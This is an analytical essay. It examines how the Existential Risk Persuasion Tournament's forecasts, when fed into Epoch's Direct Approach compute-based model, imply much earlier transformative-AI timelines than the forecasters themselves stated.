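# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts in Epoch's Direct Approach model: implied and stated AI timelines

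## The forecasting tournament and the timelines model, 2022 to mid-2023

In August 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, entered predictions from a tournament it had run in 2022 into a model that estimates when transformative AI will arrive. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu had built the model at Epoch, an institute that researches trends in AI. Epoch's own inputs gave a median arrival date of 2036. Rose Hadshar and FRI reported in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (2023) that the superforecasters' inputs moved the median to 2065 and the experts' to 2052. But when FRI had asked the same two groups directly, both thought such AI unlikely by 2070.

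"Transformative AI", or TAI, has two meanings in this comparison. Epoch AI means AI that, if widely deployed, would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. FRI's survey used a threshold for economic growth, which is met in any year when inflation-adjusted world GDP exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier full year. This is a high threshold because the world economy normally grows by a few per cent a year. Read strictly, it does not require AI to be involved. An AI system could meet Epoch's definition years before world GDP met FRI's.

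### The tournament

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It covered threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, as well as shorter-term questions about technology. Forecasts on two of the technology questions later became inputs to Epoch's model. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, said that people who debate policy on such risks already rely on unstated probabilities, and that published numbers give everyone a starting point for disagreement.

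About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate on short-run questions in earlier tournaments. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in one FRI post, while Bridget Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in another. Hadshar's post most likely swaps the two numbers, but this doesn't affect any forecast in the comparison. In the August 2023 analysis, an "expert" is any XPT participant who was not a superforecaster. About a third of the experts who answered the relevant AI questions worked in fields other than AI or existential risk. Only 14 to 19 experts answered those questions, and only 5 to 7 of them specialized in the subject.

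The tournament had four stages. Participants began by forecasting alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Later, superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other. Teams argued in writing and summarized their arguments in a shared rationale. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

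FRI rewarded forecasters for accuracy and for rationales that improved other people's forecasts. Accuracy is hard to reward when the outcome won't be known for decades. To address this, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed reciprocal scoring in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, three months before the tournament began. This method rewards forecasters for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

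Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nobody has updated them since. FRI then asked participants directly, in a closing survey, how likely they thought TAI was by 2070.

### The model's rule

Epoch put its model online in May 2023 as an interactive page where visitors could change the inputs. An AI system's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that computers perform to train it. The largest training runs of early 2023 used about 10^25 FLOP. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with fewer operations, so the model measures training in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. A run of 10^26 FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of the base year counts as 10^27 FLOP of effective compute.

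In the model, TAI arrives in the first year in which the effective compute available for a single training run exceeds a required amount. The model calculates the available compute from projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. Each simulation draws a value for every uncertain quantity and projects the years forward. After many simulations, the probability of TAI by 2050, for example, is the share in which available compute has exceeded the required amount by that year.

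Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report had much the same structure. Cotra estimated the required computation from comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that this left a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude and gave no testable intermediate predictions. They wanted to estimate the requirement directly from the measured performance of language models, hence the name Direct Approach.

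### How much compute is enough

A language model works through text in tokens, pieces of roughly three-quarters of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average, over many tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from the model's size and the amount of its training data. Barnett and Besiroglu used the law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law after the model that DeepMind built to test it:

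L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Training costs about 6ND FLOP, so for any compute budget C there is a best division between a bigger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants are A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. At the best division they give

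L − E ≈ 814 × (C/6)^−0.1535

Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of the excess loss, L − E.

The Direct Approach interprets that excess in a new way. A model's loss L on human writing is the entropy of the writing, E, which measures its inherent unpredictability, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The divergence is therefore L − E. For an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a human and the model each are to produce any given text, L − E is the average evidence per token of human text that a human wrote it. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds of a human author by about 2.7.

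Now hand the judge a text of unknown origin, at even odds. The judge reads token by token, updates by Bayes' rule, and stops on reaching 90% confidence either way. This is the sequential probability ratio test, which goes back to Abraham Wald in 1945. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the logarithm of 9 is 2.20. The judge stops on the right side nine times in ten and on the wrong side once, so the net evidence at the end averages 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats. Dividing by the evidence per token gives the expected length of the reading:

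tokens an ideal judge needs ≈ 1.76 / (L − E)

(Tokens in real prose depend on the ones before them. Barnett and Besiroglu get round this by treating language as a stationary ergodic process, one whose statistics do not drift and which a long enough sample represents fairly.)

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge updates in the same direction as the ideal judge on each piece of evidence, but more slowly, by a constant slowdown factor. A person with a slowdown of 50 needs 50 times as much text. They also consider a judge who notices only a fiftieth of the evidence but uses it perfectly, and the expected result is the same. Multiplying the ideal judge's token count by the slowdown gives what they call k-performance, the number of tokens a human judge must read, on average, to reliably tell a model's output from a human expert's.

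The last step is to choose a k-performance that would be transformative. Epoch proposes science as the task, because cheap automated research would speed up economic growth, and uses the scientific paper as its benchmark. If a judge could read a whole paper and still not tell whether a scientist or a model had written it, Barnett and Besiroglu would credit the model with the scientist's competence. They call this "indistinguishability implies competence" and trace the intuition to Alan Turing's imitation game. In their chess example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, and nearly all games end sooner, the program must play at about grandmaster level. Competence doesn't require indistinguishability, though, since a program can play Go superbly in a style no one would mistake for a human's. The compute needed for perfect mimicry is therefore an upper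 bound on the compute needed for competence, and the true requirement may be a good deal lower.

### A worked example

Epoch's central values show how the pieces fit. The threshold is about 21,000 tokens and the slowdown about 53. At 90% confidence the excess loss must then fall to

53 × 1.76 / 21,000 ≈ 0.0044 nats per token

Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, has an excess loss of about 0.25. The ideal judge would distinguish its text from human text after 7 tokens, and the human judge after about 380, or a few paragraphs. By the scaling law, reducing the excess loss to 0.0044 would take about 10^35 FLOP, compared with about 6 × 10^23 for Chinchilla.

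Because the method produces an upper bound, Epoch then adjusts the result downward. On 31 July 2023, three weeks before Hadshar's post, it began multiplying the number of orders of magnitude between the result and 10^25 FLOP by five-sevenths, so that 10^35 FLOP becomes about 10^32. Epoch gives no derivation of the fraction. It justifies the adjustment by its judgement that the bound is too high by no more than a few orders of magnitude, as long as models of the present kind remain dominant.

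The example uses single values, whereas the real model draws each quantity from a distribution, but it still shows what matters. For instance, Epoch's page prints A = 306 where Hoffmann and colleagues have 406, and the error turns out to be harmless.

| Inputs | Excess loss allowed (nats per token) | FLOP required | After the 5/7 rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central values | 0.0044 | 10^35.1 | 10^32.2 |
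| A = 306, as on Epoch's page | 0.0044 | 10^34.7 | 10^31.9 |
| Threshold of 5,600 tokens | 0.0166 | 10^31.3 | 10^29.5 |
| Slowdown of 9.84 | 0.0008 | 10^39.8 | 10^35.6 |
| Slowdown of 290 | 0.024 | 10^30.2 | 10^28.7 |

The central threshold in the third row, 21,000 tokens, is nearly four times the length of an average scientific paper, which Epoch calculates to be 5,600 tokens. Setting the threshold at the length of one paper would lower the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude. The requirement scales with the 6.5th power of the ratio of the threshold to the slowdown, so small disagreements about either lead to very large disagreements about compute.

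The threshold and the slowdown both come from a poll of Epoch's own staff. The poll gave the threshold an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and the slowdown 15th and 85th percentiles of 9.84 and 290. Epoch calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective parameter, since no one had reliable data on how fast trained readers can spot machine text. The staff also supplied three supply-side inputs: how well progress in computer vision carries over to potentially transformative models, how far algorithms can improve before they hit a limit, and how much specialised chips will add. If the threshold and the slowdown vary independently, they alone give an 80% interval for the requirement nearly 18 orders of magnitude wide before rescaling, which is only slightly narrower than the range Barnett and Besiroglu had faulted Cotra for.

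A distribution this wide puts some probability on amounts of compute that developers had already used without getting TAI. Epoch assumes TAI could have arrived at each successive scale of training run, at a rate that rises with compute, and updates on the fact that it didn't. Cutting the distribution off at 10^25 FLOP would be cruder, because a failure at that scale also makes success at 2 × 10^25 less likely. The smoothness of Epoch's updated curve depends on an exponent that Epoch simply set to 0.3.

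### Objections and replies

Nuño Sempere (2023) reviewed the report that April in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. Sempere wrote that the approach "warms my blackened heart a bit" and recommended publication, but also listed complaints.

Sempere worried a little about overfitting, because the scaling law has four adjustable constants and a floor that can only be estimated through them, but worried more about whether the law will continue to hold. The extrapolation extends about eleven orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that the constants and the form of the law are uncertain, and Sempere was content with a forecast explicitly conditional on the law continuing to hold.

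I would be less relaxed about the floor.

The calculation needs an excess loss of 0.0044 nats, which is meaningful only if E matches the true entropy of human text to within a few thousandths of a nat. If models of this kind level off just 0.01 nats above the true entropy, k-performance tops out at about 9,300 tokens, and no amount of compute would raise it to 21,000.

Sempere more mildly questioned the assumption that language is ergodic, wondering whether texts that contain new scientific discoveries might break it. That would be a problem for the method, since its test case is the scientific paper. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that natural language is not really ergodic, but defend the assumption as a useful approximation.

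The slowdown factor irritated Sempere more, because a judge who knew of being 50 times too slow could correct for it and update faster. Human judges probably also take some evidence to point the wrong way. Sempere made the technical point that if a model's output were nearly perfect apart from an occasional giveaway, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures, a single giveaway would carry the judge well past 90% confidence. The example is also evidence against a constant slowdown, though Sempere did not draw that conclusion, since people spot a malformed hand at once. With no slowdown, the central threshold would require about 10^46 FLOP. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to address such doubts. Volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure of its source, and the researchers would compare their stopping points with the ideal judge's.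 That would measure the slowdown and test whether it stays constant across kinds of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to general internet text, not scientific papers. Epoch sees no reason why the relationship should not extend to scientific writing, according to *Now THIS is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis' 2024 explainer of the method, but this is an untested expectation. A harder problem is that a reader cannot tell from a paper's text whether anyone ran the experiment. Barnett's defence was that a paper experts judge to be good and honest presumably comes from a process that does all the steps of research properly. This seems reasonable for mathematics, where the proof is on the page, but it is a much weaker argument for laboratory work.

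The objection that affects the dates most is that imitation is an inefficient way to build a capable system. Sempere asked for the result to be labeled more plainly as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and other readers complained that Epoch's timelines treated the bound as a best guess. Epoch responded with the five-sevenths rescaling.

Barnett and Besiroglu called the estimate for TAI "highly speculative" and noted that the method had not yet been tested empirically. They suggested testing it on noughts and crosses, chess and Go by comparing the compute it predicts with the compute that mastery actually took. According to Epoch's page, the model's output does not represent its authors' all-things-considered views.

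Early in 2023, Barnett's personal estimate of the requirement was between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, with 10^40 as a reasonable hard upper bound. Later that year, Barnett centred it on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. The centre matches the rescaled example, but the spread is much narrower than the one the staff poll implies, which is about five orders of magnitude either way even after rescaling.

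## August 2023: putting the forecasts into the model

Besides the compute requirement, the model projects how much effective compute a developer could put into a single training run each year. FRI entered the tournament's forecasts into this projection.

### How the model projects available compute

Available compute is the product of three things: the money a developer spends on the largest training run, the FLOP a dollar buys, and the gain from better algorithms. Spending and algorithms can't keep growing at recent rates for ever, so Epoch AI gave each a ceiling, using the same function for both:

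κ(v, l) = l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

Here v is the value on the uninterrupted trend and l is the ceiling. The function returns almost exactly v while v is far below l. When v reaches l, the function returns 63% of l, and as v rises further, the result approaches l without exceeding it.

For spending, the yearly updates are

S(t+1) = (1 + r/100) × S(t)

W(t+1) = (1 + w/100) × W(t)

I(t+1) = κ(S(t), (p/100) × W(t))

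S is the spending trend, which starts at $60 million and grows by r per cent a year. W is gross world product, which starts at $117 trillion in 2023 and grows by 2.6% a year in the middle case. The ceiling on spending for one run is p per cent of W, and I is the resulting investment. Epoch's middle value for p is 0.14%, or about $165 billion in 2023, with an 80% interval from 0.0137% to 1.46%.

The gain from algorithms is

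G(t) = κ(10^((t − 2022) × u × R), 10^m)

R is the rate of algorithmic progress in computer vision, in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. A rate of 0.3 OOM is a doubling each year. The multiplier u converts R into a rate for potentially transformative models, and m is the ceiling on total algorithmic progress, in OOM. In Epoch's staff poll, the middle value was 0.66 for u and 5.2 for m. With m at 5.2, better algorithms can eventually cut the compute needed for training by a factor of about 160,000.

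The FLOP a dollar buys is

F(t) = H(t) × Y(t) / 5,000

H is the speed, in FLOP per second, of a top graphics processor, the kind of chip developers use to train AI. Y is the chip's working life in seconds, and $5,000 is its price. A chip lasts three years if chips improve by 30% a year, and twelve if they stop improving. Epoch projects H from the historical trend and adds a gain from specialised chips of about 0.1 OOM a year in the middle case, capped at 250-fold. (The appendix prints "max" where a cap needs "min", which, taken literally, would make every chip 250 times faster from the start.) In 2023 a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP, so $60 million buys about 2.4 × 10^25, roughly the size of the largest runs of the time.

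Multiplying I, F and G gives the effective compute that the model compares with the requirement.

### From forecasts to inputs

Epoch published the model more than six months after the tournament closed, so FRI had not designed any question to supply its inputs. Two questions covered similar quantities. In question 46, FRI asked how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Question 48 was about training efficiency on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Participants forecast how much it would improve over AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, by the end of 2024 and 2030. Hadshar took current spending and its growth from question 46 and the rate of algorithmic progress from question 48. No question matched the compute requirement, so Hadshar kept Epoch's values for it.

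| Input | Epoch | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (OOM a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Current spending on the largest run | $60m | $35m | $60m |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91.4% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |

Epoch's ranges are 80% intervals and the tournament's are 90% ranges. Epoch's $60 million is an estimate for 2023, while the groups' figures are their median forecasts for 2024.

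Each growth rate is the rate that connects forecasts for two dates. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, had already used this method in July for Cotra's model. It showed the superforecasters' median spending doubling every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, or growing about 8.6% a year, from $35 million to about $300 million. For the low end of each range, Hadshar used the group's 5th percentile forecasts for both dates, and for the high end, the 95th percentile forecasts.

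FRI left out its forecasts of hardware prices. They came from question 47, on the retail price of a widely used processor, whereas the adjustable input in Epoch's model covers only the extra gain from specialised chips. The omission probably shortened the implied timelines. The superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, a gain of 2 orders of magnitude between 2023 and 2050. In Epoch's middle case, specialised chips alone add 2.4 orders of magnitude by 2050, on top of the ordinary trend.

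### Why the forecasters expected slow growth

Teams with low spending forecasts mostly took the cost of current projects and applied a modest multiplier. They argued that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had cost only $4.6 million. One team noted that an older trend would have put the largest run at $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the whole budget of the biggest companies. Google and Meta were cutting costs. One team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, because Chinchilla had shown that developers needed more data rather than bigger models, and data was scarce. Some forecasters thought the recent spending might just have been researchers showing off. Others expected developers to build future systems from modules that were each cheap to train, or thought that a sensible limit of a few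 months per experiment would also limit the cost.

Forecasters who predicted high spending based their estimates on what someone might be able to pay. They argued that rich companies were competing hard, that AI would earn more as it improved, and that governments might launch something like the Manhattan Project. One thought an AI-driven economic boom could make the maximum spending arbitrarily high.

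The case for low spending looked better in October 2022 than it does with later information. If Epoch's estimate that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in August 2022 is right, the superforecasters' $35 million for 2024 was already too low when they gave it, as Hadshar points out. The teams also expected better algorithms and cheaper chips to hold spending down, which assumes that developers would keep the savings instead of training larger models. That expectation of better algorithms also fits badly with the slow algorithmic progress that the model combines with the superforecasters' low spending.

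To forecast algorithmic progress, the teams relied mainly on an OpenAI series in which the best method of May 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Extending that trend gives a factor of 382 by 2024 and 9,768 by 2030. Forecasters above the median largely followed the trend, sometimes adding that the technology was young, that scarce compute would make efficiency more valuable, or that quantum computing might help. Those below the median expected growth to slow towards normal rates. They argued that researchers cared more about scale and accuracy than about efficiency, that a shift to explainable AI might need more compute, and that training a good image classifier might always require some minimum amount of compute. OpenAI's public leaderboard had also received no new submissions, which one team read as a lack of interest.

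According to Hadshar, these forecasts imply much slower progress than in the recent past. For algorithms, that depends on which estimate of past progress one uses. The forecasters had an estimate of a 44-fold gain in seven years, or 0.23 OOM a year. The superforecasters' median forecast, a doubling every 1.6 years, is 0.19 OOM a year, about 80% of that rate. Epoch's faster rate came from an analysis of computer vision that Erdil and Besiroglu published in December 2022, after forecasts had closed.

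The gap on spending is much harder to explain this way. Epoch's range of 34–91.4% growth a year came from the very largest runs and was cautious. Cottier's 2023 analysis, which Epoch drew on, found that the cost of final training runs across many systems had roughly tripled every year from 2009 to 2022.

### The results

| Inputs from | Median year of TAI | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2070 | Chance by 2100 |
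|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 2036 | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2065 | 38% | 53% | 66% |
| Experts | 2052 | 49% | 65% | 74% |

When FRI changed one input at a time, yearly growth in spending made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Current spending hardly mattered. A calculation outside the model, using the middle value of each input, shows why. It leaves out hardware, which is the same in all three cases.

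| Middle case in 2050 | Epoch | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $320bn | $330m | $1.5bn |
| Gain from algorithms since 2022 | 10^5.2 | 10^2.7 | 10^3.5 |
| Shortfall against Epoch from spending (OOM) | – | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Shortfall against Epoch from algorithms (OOM) | – | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The superforecasters' $330 million is slightly above the $300 million they forecast because the model starts a year earlier and the calculation uses the midpoint of their range. Starting from $35 million instead of $60 million accounts for only 0.2 of the 3 OOM gap. In 2036, Epoch's median year, the superforecasters are about 2.5 OOM behind Epoch on each of spending and algorithms, which fits FRI's finding that the two inputs matter almost equally.

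Together, the superforecasters' slower inputs give about 300,000 times less effective compute in 2050 than Epoch's inputs. The probability of TAI by then falls only from 70% to 38%, because Epoch's distribution for the compute needed for TAI is so wide that much of it still lies below the lower 2050 projection.

Later in the century, the ceilings on spending and algorithms bring the groups' results closer to Epoch's. In the middle case, both of Epoch's trends reach their ceilings in about 2040. Available compute then grows slowly, and the probability of TAI rises by only ten points between 2050 and 2100. With the superforecasters' trends, algorithms don't reach their ceiling until the 2070s and spending doesn't reach its ceiling this century, so the probability rises by 28 points over the same fifty years.

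When Hadshar put the superforecasters' median forecasts into Cotra's model, it gave a later median, about 2090, and a probability of about 35% by 2070. Hadshar also used their hardware forecasts, which explains some of the difference, but Cotra's compute requirement was different too. The 2065 date therefore depends heavily on the compute requirement, which the superforecasters did not forecast.

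### How well the method holds up

The most consequential problem, which the post doesn't discuss, comes from entering only the two ends of the superforecasters' range for algorithmic progress, 0.09 to 0.2 OOM a year. Their median of 0.19 is close to the top of that range, but Epoch's appendix models this input as a normal distribution, which is centred on the midpoint. This lowers the central rate to 0.145. At 0.19, algorithms would gain 3.5 OOM by 2050, about the same as in the experts' case, instead of 2.7. Interpolating between the two groups' results suggests a median date nearer 2058 than 2065.

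Joining equal percentiles across years also leaves out most of the uncertainty about growth. The superforecasters' 5th and 95th percentiles for spending in 2024 were $10 million and $70 million. Growing at 6.4% and 11% a year respectively, these amounts reach about $50 million and $1 billion in 2050. Spending could also grow from $35 million to $1 billion and stay within both years' ranges. That would be growth of 14% a year, but the model's range stopped at 11%. A wider range would give fast growth more weight, though even 14% is far below the bottom of Epoch's interval.

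FRI also entered 90% ranges where the model takes 80% intervals. Hadshar notes that the two aren't directly comparable, since each end of a tournament range is the median of many people's 5th or 95th percentiles. The mismatch makes the model's distributions about 28% too wide, which hardly matters because the ranges are so narrow.

ImageNet is a poor proxy for frontier language models, but this matters less for the Direct Approach than for Cotra's model, because Epoch's own baseline comes from computer vision and the multiplier u corrects everyone's rate in the same way. The multiplier can't correct a forecast of stagnation that someone made because a leaderboard was out of date. Question 48 also covered only the period to 2030, whereas the model applies the answer until algorithms approach their limit.

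Question 46 is flawed in a subtler way because FRI didn't tell participants how much compute TAI might need. Their spending forecasts therefore reflect their own doubts about what the money would buy. Someone who believed a $10 billion run would produce TAI would presumably expect a developer to pay for it. The model combines Epoch's compute requirement with spending forecasts from people who may reject that requirement.

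The groups were small, with 31 or 32 superforecasters per question and about half as many experts, few of whom specialized in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so neither column is clearly more trustworthy. Using only forecasts from participants who also answered the closing survey changed the probabilities by at most one percentage point.

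The model draws random values, so each run gives a slightly different answer, and FRI reported averages of five runs. Three of about fifty results fell after 2100, many decades from the others, and FRI dropped them after Epoch's team agreed they were probably a glitch. Three days after the post appeared, Epoch fixed a fault that had made some consecutive runs with identical inputs return identical results, so some of FRI's averages may contain fewer than five independent runs. That day Epoch also fixed a fault that had produced extremely low compute requirements in a small share of simulations.

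Hadshar's post gives Epoch's default for algorithmic progress as 0.21–0.65 OOM a year in one table and 0.35–0.75 in another. Epoch had replaced the second range on 31 July. Both tables show the same median of 2036, so it is unclear which default produced it. The older range would give about ten times as much effective compute by 2036, but almost no more by 2050, when algorithmic progress has reached its ceiling under either range. Hadshar also writes that neither group's ranges overlap with Epoch's. This is true of the older default but not of the newer one, because the experts' range for algorithmic progress reaches 0.23, slightly above the newer default's lower bound of 0.21.

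The post's results table gives an implied probability of TAI by 2070 of 53% for superforecasters and 65% for experts, but a caveat in the same post gives 35% and 46%. Hadshar had obtained the 35% figure from Cotra's model in July, so the sentence was most likely left over from the July post. The table is more reliable because its probabilities are consistent with the median years, whereas a group that gave TAI a 35% chance by 2070 could not have a median of 2065.

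## Why the forecasters' stated timelines were longer than the implied ones

In FRI's closing survey, the median superforecaster gave TAI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070 and the median expert gave it 16%, far below the model's 53% and 65%.

FRI ran the survey between November 2022 and February 2023, so some participants probably answered after ChatGPT came out. Seventy-eight superforecasters and 58 or 59 experts took part (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They answered alone, and FRI offered no reward for accuracy.

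FRI also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that causes a comparably profound transformation. In a third question, it asked whether world GDP would exceed its earlier peak by more than 15% in any year up to 2100. This question used the survey's own threshold for TAI, but with a later deadline.

| Median answer | Superforecasters | Experts |
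|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2070 | 3.75% | 16% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| Growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | 3% | 10% |
| Implied by the model: TAI by 2070 | 53% | 65% |

The 23 AI specialists among the experts gave 15% for TAI and 20% for AGI, slightly lower than the experts as a whole, so the gap doesn't come from asking people who knew little about AI.

### What the groups had said during the tournament

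The tournament included two questions about advanced AI, which participants answered after months of discussion and with rewards on offer. In one, they gave the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters' medians were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The experts' medians for the same years were 3%, 45.5% and 85%.

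The other question asked when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Both were later than the dates at the time on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which were 2028 for an easier version of the question and 2040 for a harder one.

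These answers are far closer to the model's output than the survey's are. Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2100 answers about Bostrom gives 42% by 2070 for superforecasters and 61% for experts, against the model's 53% and 65%. Most of the gap between the model and the survey is therefore a difference between two sets of answers about AGI from participants in the same tournament. For superforecasters, those two sets differ by 29 points, with the survey at 13%.

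Only 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, so most survey respondents never did. Those who didn't answer may have been more skeptical than those who did, but answers to the growth question suggest that the superforecasters, at least, were not. The 34 superforecasters who answered it during the tournament gave 2.75%, and the 78 who answered it in the survey gave 3%.

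In their written arguments for late dates, the teams mostly questioned whether compute would be enough. Several teams expected AGI to need at least one more scientific breakthrough. One argued that earlier machine learning methods had also advanced quickly before reaching their limits, and that nobody can tell when growth will slow while it is still exponential. Others said that most human behavior leaves no digital record to train on, or that a system good at separate tasks might still fail to generalize. Teams also mentioned regulation, war, and attacks on AI systems by states and criminals. One team repeated an argument it credited to Bostrom, that we may live in a simulation whose operators would stop us from building AGI.

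Teams arguing for earlier dates cited recent language and image models, the possibility that scaling alone would be enough, and the fact that other people's forecasts were moving earlier. Others replied that AI had attracted optimistic predictions for about 75 years and that a couple of impressive years shouldn't outweigh that record.

### An economic event and a technical one

The survey defined TAI by economic growth and the model does not, so a forecaster could accept the model's date and still doubt that world output would ever grow by 15% in a year.

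This makes the AGI answers the fairer comparison, but using them only narrows the gap from 49 percentage points to 40 in both groups. FRI's definition of AGI is still demanding, since systems that fully substitute for human labor would presumably have to do physical work too, and do it cheaply. Bostrom might affirm that AGI exists well before robots can do physical work such as rewiring a house.

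Dividing each group's median probability of growth above 15% by its median probability of AGI gives a rough idea of how the group connected the two. If only AGI could cause such growth, superforecasters gave that growth about a 30% chance by 2070 given AGI by then, and experts gave it 64%.

Later work by FRI shows that doubts about growth are common even among people asked to assume very capable AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed five groups, including academic economists and highly accurate forecasters, and described a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses human performance on many cognitive and physical tasks. According to its summary, the median economist expected US growth of 3.5% a year in that scenario, compared with 2.5% overall. These forecasts cover one country and were made several years after the tournament. Still, 3.5% is so far below 15% that a low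 probability of TAI, as the earlier survey defined it, is little evidence of when someone expects powerful AI.

A smaller study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* by Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), found the same combination of views among people much like the XPT's superforecasters. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, eleven skeptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, debated eleven people who were worried about it. The skeptics' median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. But some skeptics expected a "long tail" of tasks that would still need people, and the skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

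FRI chose these skeptics for their views on risk, and they answered after the release of GPT-4, so their 90% can't be used as an estimate of what the XPT's superforecasters believed in 2022. But it does make the 74.8% by 2100 on the Bostrom question seem less likely to be an accident of wording.

### Doubts about the compute requirement

Judging by the tournament commentary, Hadshar thought the forecasters would probably not accept the model's assumptions. The teams' arguments about missing breakthroughs and missing data support this. So does Rosenberg and colleagues' finding that skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, since the Direct Approach is such an argument.

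Forecasters may instead have accepted the compute requirement but expected obstacles after developers met it. Cotra had made this point about the biological anchors model in a passage that Hadshar quotes, saying that data, testing and regulation could delay TAI for some years after the compute became affordable. Over longer periods, Cotra expected the model to put TAI too late, because researchers would probably find some other route to it.

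Temporary obstacles can't explain much of the gap in 2070. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 38% chance that enough compute is available by 2050. If every obstacle took another twenty years to clear, the chance of TAI by 2070 would still be 38%, nearly three times the 13% they gave AGI. To reach 13%, they would have to expect obstacles lasting several decades, or think that Epoch's compute requirement is much too low. The second explanation seems to fit what the teams wrote about AGI better. Slow adoption and tasks that only people can do are enough to explain a low forecast for growth above 15%.

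### How much thought the answers received

Some of the survey answers contradict each other. The probability of a year of 15% growth by 2100 can't be lower than the probability by 2070, but superforecasters' median forecasts were 3.75% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, and experts' were 16% and 10%. The same number of people answered both questions, and if each of them had been consistent, the median for 2100 could not have been lower. Only one of the questions used the phrase "transformative AI", and some respondents may have reacted to the phrase instead of the definition.

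Answers about AGI also changed with the question format. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%, and the two-year difference between the deadlines is too small to explain these gaps.

The superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, but about a quarter of them gave a probability close to or above the model's 53%.

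All this is a reason to treat the survey figures as rough, especially the experts'. It doesn't support the model's 53%, though, because that figure depends on Epoch's estimate of how much compute TAI needs, and careless answers about growth aren't evidence about that. Raising the superforecasters' 2100 figure to 3.75%, or lowering their 2070 figure to 3%, would remove the contradiction, but neither change would bring them much closer to the model. The experts' case is less clear. During the tournament they gave a 19% chance of growth above 15% by 2100, which is consistent with 16% by 2070, so their survey answer of 10% for 2100 may be the careless one.

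### How far the forecasters could have believed the model

The stated probabilities set a limit on how much a forecaster could have believed the model. Suppose a forecaster gives credence c to the model being right. If it is right, the chance of TAI by 2070 is M, the implied probability. If it is wrong, the chance is some other number q. The forecaster's overall probability P should then be

P = c × M + (1 − c) × q

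Since q can't be negative, c can be at most P/M. This maximum is about 7% (0.0375/0.53) for a superforecaster at 3.75% and about 25% (0.16/0.65) for an expert at 16%.

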